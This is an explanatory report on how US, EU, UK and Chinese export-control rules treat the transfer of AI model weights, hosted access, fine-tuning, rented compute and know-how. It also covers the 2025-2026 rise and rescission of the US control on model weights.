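# What Counts as Transfer of Dangerous AI Capabilities under Export Controls and Access Regimes

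## What a developer can hand over, and why the word "transfer" matters

Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or information go to foreign recipients. Under arms treaties, states promise not to pass on certain weapons and, in some treaties, not to help anyone else acquire them. Lawmakers and diplomats wrote these rules for things that somebody ships, sends or teaches. An artificial intelligence (AI) model fits them less easily, because its developer can let a foreign firm use most of the model's capabilities without sending the model anywhere.

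The part of a model that a developer can hand over is its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights at home may still let a foreign company, agency or research group (the partner) query the model, adapt it, rent chips to train another one, or learn from the developer's engineers. If the law counts such an act as a transfer, the developer may need a licence or may have to refuse; otherwise, it can usually go ahead without asking for permission.

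Lawyers do not agree on what counts as an export. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from two of its models. Discussing the order in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought it far from clear that remote use of a model is an export at all. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, was unsure whether the thing exported was the weights, the act of running the model, or the capability itself.

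### Dangerous capabilities and the control of their spread

A capability is something a model can do, or can help a person do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, classes capabilities as dangerous if they increase a system's potential to cause mass harm, such as through weapons development or cyber-offence. Developers set more concrete thresholds in their safety policies. One threshold, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is a model that could enable a malicious non-expert to make a viable pandemic agent.

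The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured a cyber capability directly. It built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take people 20 hours to complete. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI later reported 6 of 10 for a newer version. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result is evidence only about weakly defended systems.

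For biology the evidence is less direct. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. An attacker would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Researchers try to measure how much a model helps with "uplift studies", which compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Earlier studies found little or no effect. A more recent one found substantial help, though on harmless stand-in tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists more such studies and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk among the priorities for biological and chemical security.

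Both capabilities are dual-use. A network's defenders want to find its weaknesses before an attacker does, and a vaccine laboratory needs its virology protocols to work. This is a large part of why governments license such things instead of banning them, since a licence lets an official approve one recipient and refuse another.

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main rules for civilian items that also have military uses. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items, military technical data and defense services. Under the EAR, whether an item needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. A licence requirement based on the user or the use is called an end-use control.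 The EAR cover physical objects and also "technology", which here means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein explains that releasing such technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"), and that BIS can immediately impose a new licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter.

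Export restrictions depend heavily on the destination. US policy is to refuse nearly all licences for weapons, military equipment and military services to countries under a US arms embargo. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, applies the same reasoning to advanced AI chips because they can aid military services. With friendlier countries, officials worry more about diversion, in which a recipient passes the item on to somebody who could not have bought it.

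Treaties bind states, which comply by licensing or forbidding what their companies and laboratories do. The best-known ones cover nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They can apply broadly. Bengio and colleagues warn that researchers who merely study how much AI helps with weapons development may accidentally violate the Biological or Chemical Weapons Convention.

Governments try to act before a capability spreads because they can do little afterwards. Hoefer describes two ways to decide which models to control. Officials can judge a model by what it adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, which keeps controls rare, or they can control any model that has a sensitive capability. Hoefer takes the second approach seriously even though it would cover nearly every leading model, because nobody can "un-export" a capability and proof that a model adds something new may come too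 late. Under either approach, the government must also decide which acts the control covers.

### Five things that can pass to a partner

*Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the observation that a model is both a file, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which people can use. A developer can share the file, or it can keep the file and give a partner limited use of the tool. These two options leave the partner in very different positions, and most of the difficulty with the word "transfer" comes from the second.

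A partner that receives a model's weights can run, copy and alter the model on its own machines with nobody watching. It avoids the cost of training, which for leading models runs to hundreds of millions of dollars. It can also undo the developer's safety training by training the model further on examples it chooses. Bengio and colleagues treat public release as irreversible because no one can recall the copies. A private handover to one partner is less severe because a contract can oblige the partner to delete its copy, but the developer has no good way to check that no other copies exist.

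With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers and the partner uses the model through a website or a programming interface (an API). Afterwards the partner holds only an account and any answers it has saved. The developer can watch the queries, filter them, withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful, or close the account. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes this arrangement, which Shevlane named structured access, by the developer's power to enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. Revoking access prevents further use, but the developer cannot take back answers it has already given. A partner with enough of those answers may try distillation, training a second model on them.

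Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen data to change what it does, and some developers offer it as a hosted service. The partner uploads examples, the developer's servers run the training, and the partner queries the altered model without ever holding its weights. The developer can delete the altered model at any time. Shevlane saw such arm's-length arrangements as a way to permit some modifications and block others. But the partner keeps its training examples and whatever it has learned about which examples change the model's behaviour, including its refusals.

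Granting computing power is different because the partner may never use the developer's model. It rents chips in someone else's data centre and trains its own model. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from BIS that such a service fell outside the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". That is true of the chips, but the advice leaves out the weights of the new model, which the customer takes away and the provider cannot reclaim by ending the rental. By January 2025 BIS had noticed this problem, and it warned in the text of its AI Diffusion Rule that renting out computing power to companies from most countries to train a controlled model created a substantial risk that the weights would go abroad without a licence. BIS rescinded that rule in November 2026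 and set up a narrower control in the same document. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the new control targets large-scale remote computing for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, including China.

Know-how is the hardest thing for a developer to take back. If its engineers teach the partner's staff how to prepare data, run a large training job or get the best performance out of a finished model, the developer can cancel future lessons but can't undo past ones. Shevlane argues that "how to" information is also hard to disclose in part, because there is no amount that is enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often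 offensive. Users couldn't generate replies without that code, but those who found a substitute online had a fully working chatbot. Some know-how is tacit, meaning practical skill that people usually pick up by working alongside those who have it, and they can learn it without anyone intending to teach them.

### Access comes in degrees

There are no sharp lines between these forms. Bengio and colleagues list seven ways of sharing a model, from fully closed to fully open, and hosted access itself ranges from typing questions to examining the model's internal workings. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) maps that range for external evaluators, the outside specialists who test a model for dangerous capabilities before its release. It grades the access evaluators get to the model, the information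 they get about it and the time they have.

Black-box access means sending queries and reading the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view inside, such as the probabilities that the model gave to each possible next word, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. With white-box access the evaluator can see and change the model's internal states, obtain the signals that guide training, and define for itself what further training should reward. Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels:

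| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning | Substantial | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days |

None of the levels requires the weights to leave the developer's servers, since even white-box work can run through an API or on the developer's premises. But the deeper levels still reveal some of the information those servers protect. An evaluator may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design from next-word probabilities, and Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting that access to internal states and training signals could let someone reconstruct internal parameters or even weights. They think safeguards can probably manage these risks. When they wrote, no external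 evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

The scale was made for judging safety tests and does not rank access by danger. Black-box access in this scheme can include a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and the ability to turn off the filters around it. A malicious evaluator at AL1 could ask that version for help with a cyberattack, while a customer whose fine-tuning job the developer has vetted may get much less help, despite having formally deeper access. Evaluators at any level who work for several companies could also carry tacit knowledge from one to the next.

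### A developer and a company in an allied state

Suppose that a US developer has a model with cyber capabilities of the kind that AISI measured. A company in an allied state, under no embargo, wants to use it to find weaknesses in its customers' networks. The company employs engineers of several nationalities. The developer is considering five grants:

- (a) A hosted account. The partner's staff query the model over the internet, and the weights stay in the United States.
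- (b) Hosted fine-tuning. The partner uploads its own examples and then queries the altered version, which also stays on the developer's servers.
- (c) Rented computing power for training. The partner trains a model of its own on chips that the developer rents to it, and keeps the resulting weights.
- (d) A course taught by the developer's engineers. They show the partner's staff how to train and test such a model, and hand over no part of their own.
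- (e) Encrypted weights on the partner's servers. The partner stores a complete copy that it cannot read, and the developer keeps the key.

One way to implement grant (e), the least familiar, is a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that can use the key and run the model without showing either to the machine's owner. Charnock and colleagues discuss enclaves as a tool for evaluators and expect that they must handle very large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale. Shevlane also considered protected copies on users' own hardware, but preferred the cloud, where a developer has more ways to control use and the user has no copy to tamper with. Grant (e) puts a full copy of the model abroad that the partner cannot run alone, whereas grant (a) lets the partner run the model all day without putting any of it abroad.

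Export control law and arms treaties offer five candidate tests for whether a grant is a transfer:

- Movement or release: the item crosses a border, or someone reveals its contents to a foreign person.
- Making available: the holder puts the item within the recipient's reach, whether or not the recipient takes it up.
- Assistance: someone helps the recipient to acquire or build the capability, even if no item changes hands.
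- Authorised use: the recipient gets the power to use the thing.
- Preparation: someone trains, equips or plans with the recipient for use, before the recipient has any power to use the thing.

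## Export and release: the United States test for intangible technology

US export law relies mostly on two of these tests, movement and release. BIS's *Part 734* contains the definitions and sets the scope of the EAR. Every item in the United States, and every item of US origin anywhere in the world, is "subject to the EAR". BIS therefore has jurisdiction over these items, but a developer needs a licence only if its act is an export, or one of a few related acts, and another part of the regulations requires a licence for that item, destination, user or use. Many of these requirements come from the Commerce Control List, which gives each listed item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An unlisted item is labelled EAR99 and can go to most countries without a licence.

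### Which acts count

Part 734 defines four acts that may need a licence:

- Export: an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner. Emailing a file to Berlin counts, and so does carrying it there on a laptop.
- Deemed export: releasing or otherwise transferring technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The destination is that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.
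- Reexport: shipping an item from one foreign country to another, or releasing technology or source code in one foreign country to a national of another.
- Transfer (in-country): a change in the end use or end user of an item within one foreign country.

The last definition extends the EAR to what happens to an item after it leaves the United States. If a developer lawfully sent weights to a partner in an allied state, the partner would make an in-country transfer if it passed them to another firm in the same city or put them to a new use. The definition does not cover a model that stays on servers in the United States.

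Nationality matters for releases to people. US permanent residents and people with protected status fall outside the deemed-export rule, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. For everyone else, only the latest citizenship or permanent residency counts, so an Iranian-born engineer who later became a French citizen is treated as French. Part 734 also exempts many releases by a foreign company to its own regular employees, if the company itself may receive the technology.

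Villasenor (2016), in *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing*, contrasted export control, which mainly concerns the movement of data, with privacy and security rules, which are closely tied to access. If controlled data is found on a server in Europe, whether someone broke US law will often depend on whether the data came there from the United States.

BIS has used broader tests for particular items. A person in the United States exports certain spacecraft by transferring registration, control or ownership to a foreigner, even if the spacecraft stays where it is. For some encryption software, an export includes making the software available for transfer abroad without adequate precautions against unauthorised downloads. The general definition contains neither extension, which is some evidence that BIS did not mean it to cover every case in which a foreigner gains control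 of an item or could access it.

### Technology, and the awkward case of weights

Part 772 of the EAR defines technology as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. Many entries on the control list narrow this with the word "required". Technology is required only if it is peculiarly responsible for reaching the performance or function that the list controls. The regulations give the example of a product that BIS controls only if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Production methods that reach only 399 megahertz are not required technology, even if the manufacturer also uses them to make the faster product. The control covers only the additional methods that bring the product to 400 megahertz or more.

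This narrows what a developer's engineers might export by teaching. A control that used the word would cover only the know-how that takes a model past a listed threshold, not general lessons on machine learning. The word has no effect, however, unless the list contains a threshold.

Weights do not fit well into the EAR's categories of software and technology. The EAR defines software as programs, which are sequences of instructions that a computer can execute, whereas weights are numbers that such a program reads. Weights are not obviously technology either, since technology is information about how to make or use an item, and the weights are most of the item itself. This matters because, under Part 734, information outside the definition of technology is generally not subject to the EAR. When BIS decided to control weights in 2025, it gave them a number beginning with 4E, which classifies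 them as technology (E) rather than software (D).

Published technology and software are not subject to the EAR. Under section 734.7, they count as published once someone makes them available to the public without restricting further sharing, for example by posting them on an open website. Weights that anyone may download and share are therefore outside the regulations, however capable the model. Selling subscriptions to a hosted model does not publish its weights, because subscribers never receive them.

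This rule has two exceptions, both for things the government considers dangerous. Some published encryption software stays subject to the EAR, as do files posted online that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to produce a firearm or its frame or receiver. BIS could presumably write a similar exception for weights, but it has not.

### Revealing versus being able to look

Under section 734.15, technology or source code is released when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection "reveals" it, or when someone exchanges it with a foreign person orally or in writing. Seeing a controlled machine on a factory tour is not a release if the visitor learns nothing from it about how to build one. BIS adopted this wording in June 2016, in a rule that rewrote most of the definitions discussed here.

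In the notice that accompanied the 2016 rule, BIS confirmed that theoretical or potential access is not a release. If a foreign engineer's account lets her open a folder of controlled designs, no release occurs under the EAR until she opens it. Once she does, whoever gave her the access may have made an unlicensed export.

The practical case for drawing the line at actual access is that almost every large company has foreign staff with broad permissions on its network, and a rule based on potential access would put most of these companies in constant breach. The drawback is that the test depends on an event the company may not notice. A government worried about irreversible losses might prefer to apply the rule when the company grants permission, since a licence is of little use after someone has read the file.

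The older definition of release was wider in one respect. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also included applying personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States to situations abroad. Under that wording, an engineer could release technology just by doing skilled work in another country. Section 734.15 no longer includes this, so the engineer's work is now a release only if it reveals technology to someone. Military work comes under the ITAR's stricter rules on defense services.

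BIS closed one gap by requiring the same authorisation for an act that causes a release as for an export, even when the release is "to yourself". Someone abroad who uses a borrowed password to open a controlled file therefore cannot avoid the requirement by arguing that nobody sent the file.

### Source code and object code

The deemed-export rule covers source code but explicitly excludes object code. Source code is the text that programmers write, and a person who reads it can learn how the program works and change or rebuild it. Object code is the compiled version that the computer runs, and a person can use it without learning much about how it was made. The exclusion makes sense if the rule is meant to stop people from leaving the country with know-how. The exclusion applies only to people inside the United States, so sending controlled object code abroad is still an export.

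A developer in California who lets a foreign engineer work with model weights could be making a deemed export to the engineer's home country if weights are technology, as the 4E number implied, but not if they are like object code. Weights resemble object code in that people can run them easily but can hardly read them. However, anyone with the weights can also retrain the model cheaply, which is not true of most compiled programs, and researchers who examine a model's internal states learn something about how it works.

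### Three opinions on cloud computing

The regulations do not directly address the use of a program that stays on somebody else's server. BIS has addressed it in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering a company's questions on stated facts.

The earliest opinion, BIS (2009), answered an October 2008 letter about firms that sell computing capacity over the internet. Their customers stored data or ran pre-determined programs on their own data. Customers might download some software to connect, but it was generally open source, and the provider could not see which application a customer was running. BIS concluded, in a passage WilmerHale quotes, that such a service falls outside the EAR because nothing controlled goes to the user. The conclusion changes if the provider sends controlled software. It also changes if the provider supplies unpublished manuals, instructions or consulting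 on how to use the service, because those can be technology.

The company also asked who exports the results when a foreign customer takes them out of the United States. BIS reasoned that the provider is not the exporter because the customer receives the main benefit. But the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States, so the customer, who is abroad, cannot be the exporter either. On these facts, the results leave the country without an exporter. In 2009 this was probably a minor oddity about simulation output, but it matters more when the result is a newly trained model.

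Under two other answers, providers do not have to ask about customers' nationality, because the service is outside the EAR, but they may still need a licence if they know that the service will directly help with chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or with missiles in certain countries. This restriction applies to US persons' activities, whether or not any item is subject to the EAR. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. Part 734 now also lists nuclear explosives and some military-intelligence uses among the restricted activities.

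The remaining answer concerned a licence exception for powerful computers. Exporters could ship the machines without an individual licence, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, even remotely. BIS decided that this condition applied to an identifiable machine, but not to a cloud in which nobody could tell which machine was serving which user. BIS was therefore already regulating some remote use through conditions on exported hardware. The computing-power provisions of the November 2026 rule also work through the hardware.

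On 11 January 2011 BIS issued its next opinion, *Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports*. A provider had asked whether it needed deemed-export licences for foreign administrators who maintained its systems and might see customers' controlled data. BIS answered that it did not, because the provider is not the exporter of its customers' data. The opinion left open whether the customer makes a deemed export when the provider's administrator sees that data. Nixon Peabody (2011) warned that the two opinions covered a limited range of scenarios and put the burden of compliance on cloud users. A developer could not rely on the 2011 reasoning to show its own weights to its foreign staff, because the technology belongs to the developer and not to a customer.

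The closest precedent for hosted access is BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). The company requesting the opinion described an online shop where customers use all of an application's features without downloading it. It also asked whether foreign government users would need a licence to use certain encryption software in the same way. BIS found no export of software in either case, because the program stays on a US server while the foreign user sends data to it and receives processed data back. Without an export, there was no basis for a licence requirement, even for government users who would have needed a licence to download the same program. BIS added that such an exchange may still involve an export of technology. The returned data could itself be controlled information, and so could a model's answers.

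Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* criticised this as a literalist view of software exports. It gave the example of a foreign customer who runs Photoshop on an American server and, apart from a slight lag on a poor connection, uses it exactly as if it were on their own hard drive. If the aim is to deny someone the use of a program, the file's location seems to be the wrong test.

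The criticism is fair about use, but a customer with a downloaded copy can also keep it, study it and pass it on. Another advantage of BIS's line is that a company can apply it without guessing. In DeButts's (2014) view, the three opinions completed the guidance on how providers could lawfully serve customers abroad. National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (2014) was more cautious. It agreed that a "pure cloud service" is generally outside the EAR, but identified several ways a provider could unwittingly become subject to them, such as transmitting software or technology along with the service.

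The advisory opinions are good evidence of how BIS has read its own rules, and a developer could reasonably cite them, but they do not prevent BIS from reading the rules differently for a new kind of service. They are more than a decade old and predate the 2016 definitions, although those definitions kept the emphasis on actual transmission and actual revealing. BIS confined the 2009 opinion to the facts in the request, and under Part 734 nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR.

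### Encrypted copies and the keys to them

The 2016 rule also settled when a company may keep encrypted technology or software on a foreign server without exporting it. Under section 734.18, sending, taking or storing it is not an export if all of these conditions hold:

- The technology or software is unclassified.
- The encryption runs end to end. The data stays encrypted from the originator's own security boundary to the intended recipient's, and no third party gets the means of decrypting it.
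- The cryptography meets a US federal standard (FIPS 140-2 or its successors) or is at least equally effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores the data in a country under a US arms embargo.

The originator and the recipient may be the same person, so a company can store its own files on a foreign firm's server. A service that decrypts the data in transit does not qualify, even if it re-encrypts the data moments later.

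In grant (e), the partner's servers hold encrypted weights. Assuming that weights are technology or software at all, sending them abroad on these conditions is not an export while the developer keeps the key. The partner can open the file but sees only ciphertext, and under section 734.18 the ability to access technology in this form is neither a release nor an export.

The position changes if the developer hands over the key. Under the EAR, keys, passwords and similar data are "access information" if they let a person access encrypted technology or software in unencrypted form. Section 734.19 requires anyone who provides access information, knowing that an unauthorised release would result, to have authorisation comparable to that required for the technology or software itself. For this purpose, a release of software includes object code, so the developer cannot rely on the gap in the deemed-export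 rule. A partner that uses the key to open the file also causes a release. The developer needs no licence to provide the key if it would need none to send the weights unencrypted.

The hard case is running the model in a secure enclave on the partner's premises. No foreign person has inspected the weights, so it is difficult to find a release. Yet the exemption covers only sending, taking and storing data that stays encrypted, and does not mention running it. Once the enclave decrypts the file, readable weights from the United States are on a machine abroad, which looks like an ordinary export. A developer might reply that the enclave is its own security boundary and that it is only sending data to itself, but even if that is right, the data has still reached another country in usable form. The argument that this is an export therefore seems stronger, and a cautious developer would apply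 for a licence if its weights needed one.

A December 2024 provision covers "software keys", which let users use software or hardware or renew their licence to do so. A key has the same classification as the software it unlocks and needs the same authorisation. If the software later requires an export licence, for example because the customer has been added to a government blacklist, sending that customer a renewed key requires one too.

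This provision probably does not cover the API key a customer uses to log in to a hosted model, although a literal reading might include it because the key allows the customer to use the software. The key is not access information, since it does not give access to readable weights. Section 734.19 ties the treatment of the key to the export of the software, and in the 2014 opinion BIS found no export of software when a customer merely used it in the cloud. Still, the provision regulates permission to use software separately from the software itself, which brings part of the EAR closer to the test of authorised use.

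### The rise and fall of the control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, created ECCN 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* described these as the first export controls on model weights. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) noted that they did not apply to models whose weights had been published.

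A companion provision, section 734.9(l), extended the control to weights produced abroad if the plant used to produce them, or a major component of it, was among the advanced chips and computers listed in the rule. It expressly included weights modified abroad by fine-tuning or other further training. A foreign company's own model could therefore fall under US rules because of the hardware the company had used.

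The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported this as a completed rescission, and some lawyers still describe it that way. For example, National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) dates the rescission to 2025.

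In the press release, as quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), BIS said only that it "plans to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission". BIS took eighteen months to publish that regulation. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports one attempt, a draft that BIS sent to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew in March. The official text of Part 734 on 7 April 2026 still contained section 734.9(l).

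Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the press release was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. GAO decided in May 2026 that it was. According to Holland & Knight, this meant the non-enforcement policy could not formally take effect without that submission. Pillsbury said companies had to make risk-based decisions about compliance. The control was still in the regulations in June 2026, when the Commerce Department issued its order on Anthropic's models.

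BIS formally removed ECCN 4E091 and section 734.9(l) through an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (RIN 0694-AK50), as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms. BIS (2026) released the rule on 15 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 November as the date it was published and took effect. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS as stating in the rule that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

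The new rule does not appear to replace them with another control on weights. Its data-centre controls apply to advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and associated software and technology. "Associated software and technology" is best read as covering what people need to make or run the hardware, rather than every model trained on it. National Law Review lists the same items but not models.

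Weights that a developer keeps closed in the United States probably remain subject to the EAR as unlisted items, if they count as technology or software at all. Sending them to a company in an allied state would then ordinarily need no licence. A licence could be needed if the developer knew of a prohibited end use such as weapons development, the recipient were on a restricted list, the model matched another entry on the control list, or BIS sent the developer an is-informed letter.

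## Making available, title and control: how other regimes define transfer

An engineer saves a file of controlled technology in a shared folder on her company's server. A colleague abroad has a password and permission to open it but hasn't done so. Under the EAR this is not yet an export, because nothing has gone abroad and potential access is not a release. Other governments and treaties use different tests, and under some of them this would already be a transfer.

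### The European Union counts making available

The European Union's *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021) governs exports of dual-use items from all member states. For software and technology, export means transmission by electronic media to a destination outside the EU's customs territory, including "making available in an electronic form such software and technology" to people or companies outside that territory.

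These words don't require the recipient to download or read anything. On a literal reading, the engineer exports the file as soon as her settings let the colleague open it, even if he never does and the server stays in Frankfurt. She would have needed a licence before giving him access.

The regulation's definition of an exporter fits this reading. For electronic transfers, the exporter is whoever decides to transmit the software or technology or to make it available. The duty to get a licence therefore falls on an identifiable person who controls when it arises, and officials do not need server logs to prove who read what. But the rule can also cover a great deal of access that nobody uses. If five hundred people abroad can open a folder and only three do, the company has still made the contents available to all five hundred.

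*Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), a non-binding guide for research organisations, applies the definition to everyday situations. The EU regulation has no deemed-export rule, so a visiting researcher from outside the EU can generally work with controlled items there without a licence, although sanctions or national rules may apply. Her return home requires a licence if she takes the item with her or can still access it. Continued access requires a licence even though nobody sends her anything and only her location has changed.

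The Commission also takes the view that a researcher needs an export licence before publishing controlled technology, and that intending to make it public does not exempt them. But in the United States, posting technology openly generally takes it outside the EAR.

This applies only to items that the EU controls. For artificial intelligence research, the Commission's guide lists neural-network chips, neural computers and electronic components as examples of controlled items, but it does not list models. An exporter of unlisted items may still need a licence under the regulation's "catch-all" provisions, for example if there is a suspected link to weapons of mass destruction or to military use in a country under an arms embargo.

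It is also unclear how the definition applies to cloud computing. In a recital to the regulation, the European Union (2021) called for general licences or harmonised interpretations to ease the burden of transmissions to a cloud. In *Export controls in the context of cloud computing* (2025), the business group AmCham EU was still asking the Commission to explain what counts as an export in the cloud and who the exporter is, more than three years after the group's first paper on the subject.

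The trade association DIGITALEUROPE's *Proposed guidelines on export controls for intangible technology transfers* (2025) would treat technology as exported when a recipient outside the EU accesses it in unencrypted form. The unopened file would therefore not count as an export, nor would the use of a hosted program, as long as the user cannot reach the underlying code. These guidelines would bring the EU's position close to that of the United States.

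DIGITALEUROPE reasonably complains that interpretations differ within the EU and that this adds to exporters' costs. But its proposal is hard to reconcile with the regulation's text. If an export occurs only when someone abroad accesses the technology, the words about making available add almost nothing to "transmission". Changing the definition would achieve this result more directly, and the EU has an opportunity to do so. The European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts* (2026) announced an overall evaluation of the regulation in June 2026, and MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reported a public consultation closing on 15 October.

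### The United Kingdom looks at people, not servers

UK legislation defines the transfer of technology as a transfer from a person or place in the UK to a person or place outside it. Under the government's guidance, *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, last updated in March 2021, whether cloud storage involves a transfer depends on where the exporter and the intended recipient are, not on where the server is. For example, a company that keeps naval gun designs on foreign servers needs no licence if only its staff in the UK can open them.

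Nationality is mostly irrelevant too. An employee who opens her company's controlled files on a business trip transfers them to the country she is visiting, even if she shows them to no one.

The UK guidance treats an unopened file differently depending on how overseas users get access. If members of an overseas group will have full access to the file as soon as someone saves it, the company needs a licence before anyone does so. If each overseas user needs individual permission, it is "advisable" to get the licence before giving that permission. The milder wording suggests that, in the second case, officials see the later access as the transfer, and recommend an early licence because the company may not be able to stop the user from opening the file. In practice, a careful company would get a licence before giving access under either the UK guidance or the EU definition.

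The guidance also contains a test based on control. If a person outside the UK decides who may open an uploaded file, the upload is a transfer to that person's location. In one example, someone in Great Britain uploads technology to a server in Iceland. A person in Northern Ireland is responsible for the technology and then lets someone in Singapore open it. The guidance counts two transfers, first to Northern Ireland and then to Singapore. The first occurs because a different person now controls the technology, whether or not that person reads it.

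Encryption does not remove the licence requirement, although it can in the United States. However, it can affect who counts as an intended recipient. If a customer protects its files, for example with encryption, a cloud provider's overseas maintenance staff are not intended recipients, so the customer does not need a licence to cover them. This would be harder to argue for a partner that stores an encrypted model in order to use it.

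The UK guidance explicitly covers hosted software, with the example of a company that puts controlled design software for flight control systems on its intranet as a service. Using the software from abroad needs no licence, but accessing or downloading the results may need one if they contain controlled technology. BIS reached much the same conclusion in its 2014 opinion on cloud storefronts. The UK guidance requires a licence before a group abroad can open a controlled file, but not for letting people abroad run a controlled program.

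### China defines technology export by the deal

China's main rules on this subject are its Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export. Article 2 defines a technology export as a transfer of technology from inside China to outside it through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. Examples include assigning or licensing a patent, transferring technical secrets and providing technical services. Assigning a patent to a foreign buyer therefore counts as an export, even though the patent is already public and the buyer may learn nothing new from it. Under the US release test, there would be nothing to control in that assignment.

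The regulations prohibit the export of some technologies, require a licence for others and let parties export the rest freely. An exporter that needs a licence must obtain a letter of intent from the authorities before it enters substantive negotiations with the foreign party, so officials are involved well before any technology is shared.

A separate Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers dual-use, military and nuclear items and their technical data. It applies to transfers from China to other countries, and also when Chinese citizens or organisations provide controlled items to foreign ones. The second category need not involve a border crossing, much like the US deemed-export rule. "Provide" could be read to include giving a colleague permission to open a file, but neither the law nor the technology regulations settle the point.

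In its best-known intervention over an AI company, the Chinese government reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, which makes an AI agent for multi-step tasks such as research and coding. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, sets out the chronology. Engineers at a company founded in Beijing in 2022 reportedly built the early version of the agent. A related company in Singapore later became the public face of the business, and the headquarters and core team moved there in mid-2025. On 29 December 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Press reports put the price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

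On 8 January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether Meta's acquisition of Manus complied with laws on export control, technology transfer and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China to Review Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus* (2026). Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thought a key question was whether anyone had exported prohibited or restricted technology without a licence, according to The Independent's *China to probe Meta's acquisition of artificial intelligence startup Manus*.

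The government never publicly answered that question. On 27 April 2026, the office that reviews the security of foreign investments prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to revoke it, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The decision gave no reasons. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) inferred that Beijing was worried about the transfer of advanced technology. That motive is plausible, but according to Chambers, the only rules the authorities are known to have applied are those on foreign investment.

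An export case might have been hard to make. According to Chambers, the entry in China's export catalogue that mentions AI interfaces covers only those specifically designed for Chinese or minority languages, and public information does not show that Manus's technology falls within it. The timing also complicates such a case, because any controlled know-how that engineers took out of China presumably left when the team moved to Singapore, months before Meta bought the company.

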